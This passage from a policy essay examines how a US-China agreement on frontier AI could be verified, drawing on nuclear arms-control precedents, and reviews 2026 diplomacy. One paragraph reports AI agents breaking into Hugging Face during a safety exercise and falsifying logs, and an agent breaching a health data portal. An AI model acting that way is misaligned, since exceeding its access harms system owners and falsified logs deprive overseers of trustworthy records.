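Verification tools are more useful if the inspected side has helped to test them, as the trouble over the American X-ray scanner at Votkinsk showed. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, takes up this problem. It has American, Chinese and other authors and draws on earlier cooperation between the two countries. The paper recommends that governments first turn broad goals for AI into specific, checkable claims, then discusses three complementary approaches to checking them, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

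The names suggest rough parallels. Oversight recalls the IAEA's inspectors and auditors, and proof recalls Daley's cryptographic reports. Checks on infrastructure would be closest to Baker's chips and the counting of data centres. Some mechanisms are more mature than others, and the paper says that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. It is meant to help a dialogue and doesn't propose a treaty.

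Daley also wants joint testing before governments take fixed positions. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. That would be far too slow for AI, so he suggests short rounds that might begin with parallel national or unofficial exercises. The tests should also measure how easily someone could cheat, under assumptions both sides have accepted in advance. Otherwise, opponents could raise a new technical doubt whenever an agreement was close.

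### Six predictions

The last section listed six conditions that may have made inspection acceptable. Each suggests a prediction about AI that could turn out to be wrong.

| Condition | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier, weaker agreement | The first US-Chinese agreement on training relies on declarations and remote observation, and inspectors come later | The first agreement admits inspectors to data centres |
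| A shock | After an accident exposes a gap in existing rules, governments grant access that closes it | A serious accident exposes such a gap, and six years later (the time from the discoveries in Iraq to the Additional Protocol) nobody has wider access |
| Leadership and relations | If relations worsen sharply, a government shuts monitors out before it gives up the limits | Monitors keep their access through a crisis, for example over Taiwan |
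| Ways to hide unrelated secrets | Outsiders examine a leading laboratory's chips only with tools that hide its models and code | A government accepts such checks without these protections |
| Equal exposure | Both governments keep military computing centres closed to inspectors | Either government opens one to the other's inspectors |
| Support from industry | Rules on private data centres take effect only where the largest AI companies have helped to write them | Rules take effect and work despite those companies' opposition |

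The prediction about hiding secrets is the safest, because that condition was the most consistent of the six. The INF Treaty is a serious exception to the prediction that declarations come first, because it opened missile bases with almost no earlier inspections to build on. AI declarations would also start from a weaker position than SALT did, because satellites could count launchers but cannot count training runs.

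Events in 2026 have already partly tested the prediction about shocks. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Two months after the break-in, Washington and Beijing agreed on an emergency channel but not on access. The break-in can't have prompted the talks, which the two governments had agreed in May to start, but it may have made the channel more urgent.

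The discoveries in Iraq exposed a faulty IAEA rule, but in 2026 there was no international rule on AI training to fix. If that is why the shock led to so little, it strengthens Baker's case for building an incomplete system early, because governments would then learn from the next accident which part to fix.

Chips that report automatically might weaken the prediction about losing access. Russia could keep inspectors out by doing nothing, but to stop automatic reports a government would have to switch something off, which the other side would notice the same day. But the government could do so in minutes, so neither side could safely count on the reports continuing in a crisis.

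### Where AI differs from missiles and uranium

Private companies hold most of the secrets in AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. The nearest precedent, the Chemical Weapons Convention, suggests bringing companies in early. There are far fewer leading AI developers than chemical plants, so governments would have fewer firms to persuade, but each firm would have more power to block an agreement. AI developers would also have more to lose from an inspection, because the chips in a data centre may hold a company's most valuable product.

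Software is also easy to copy. When the Soviet Union blew up an SS-20 missile, it had one fewer, and when South Africa melted down a bomb core, inspectors could weigh the uranium. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. If a company deleted an illegal model in front of inspectors, they couldn't know whether another copy existed. IAEA-style accounting therefore doesn't work for files, and monitors have to catch a forbidden run before it finishes. Daley points out that a system that detects a run only after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning.

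Monitors may have little time to catch a violation. Under the 1990 protocol, a host announced a nuclear test 200 days ahead, more than three times the length of the 58-day run in the example. Speed also matters because it can make cheating more attractive than complying. In the original model of cheating, an attempt had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period. If faster progress raised that to 30 per cent, the expected gain from cheating would be 28 points. The deal could offer at most 20 points for compliance, so cheating would be the better choice even if monitors detected every attempt that had not yet succeeded.

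The threshold would also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, after two years a company could reach the same ability with a quarter of 10²⁶ calculations and would not have to declare the run. Some newer models also perform better when they compute for longer on each question, which needs no new training run. Daley still defends counting computation as a near-term measure, because a large run is visible and takes time, but he expects monitors will have to change what they measure as the technology changes. The parties to the 1974 test treaty never had to revise its 150-kiloton limit, whereas an AI agreement might need a new number every year or two, and each revision would give opponents another chance to argue that the agreement could not be verified.

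### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start official AI talks, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent was to lead the American side. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the planned meeting as the first official one of Trump's second term devoted only to AI.

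The two leaders met again in Washington in late September, and their governments announced the dialogue and the channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House gave no date for opening the channel. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology outlet, noted that the two sides had not made clear which incidents it would cover or what information they would share.

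Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

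Even unverified, reports of this kind could become the early, incomplete system that Baker recommended, because each government would have to build the means to collect information from its own laboratories. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that if neither side has agencies able to evaluate models and follow up, summits will produce a communication channel but no ongoing process.

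Some Americans think even this goes far enough. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argued that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommended a narrow dialogue combined with the strongest possible export controls. After the September summit, he said its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. The history only partly supports his strategy. Sanctions helped get Iran to accept the Additional Protocol in 2016, but only as part of a deal that lifted them.

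On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This exchange could matter more than the channel. If American and Chinese testers examined the same model and compared results, as American and Soviet scientists did with nuclear tests in 1988, they would at least learn whether their measurements agreed.

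Six days later, the Commerce Department issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. This pledge would be extremely hard to verify, because no satellite or chip record can show who approved an attack, and an inspector inside a command centre would learn how the other side goes to war.

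Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that there were no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
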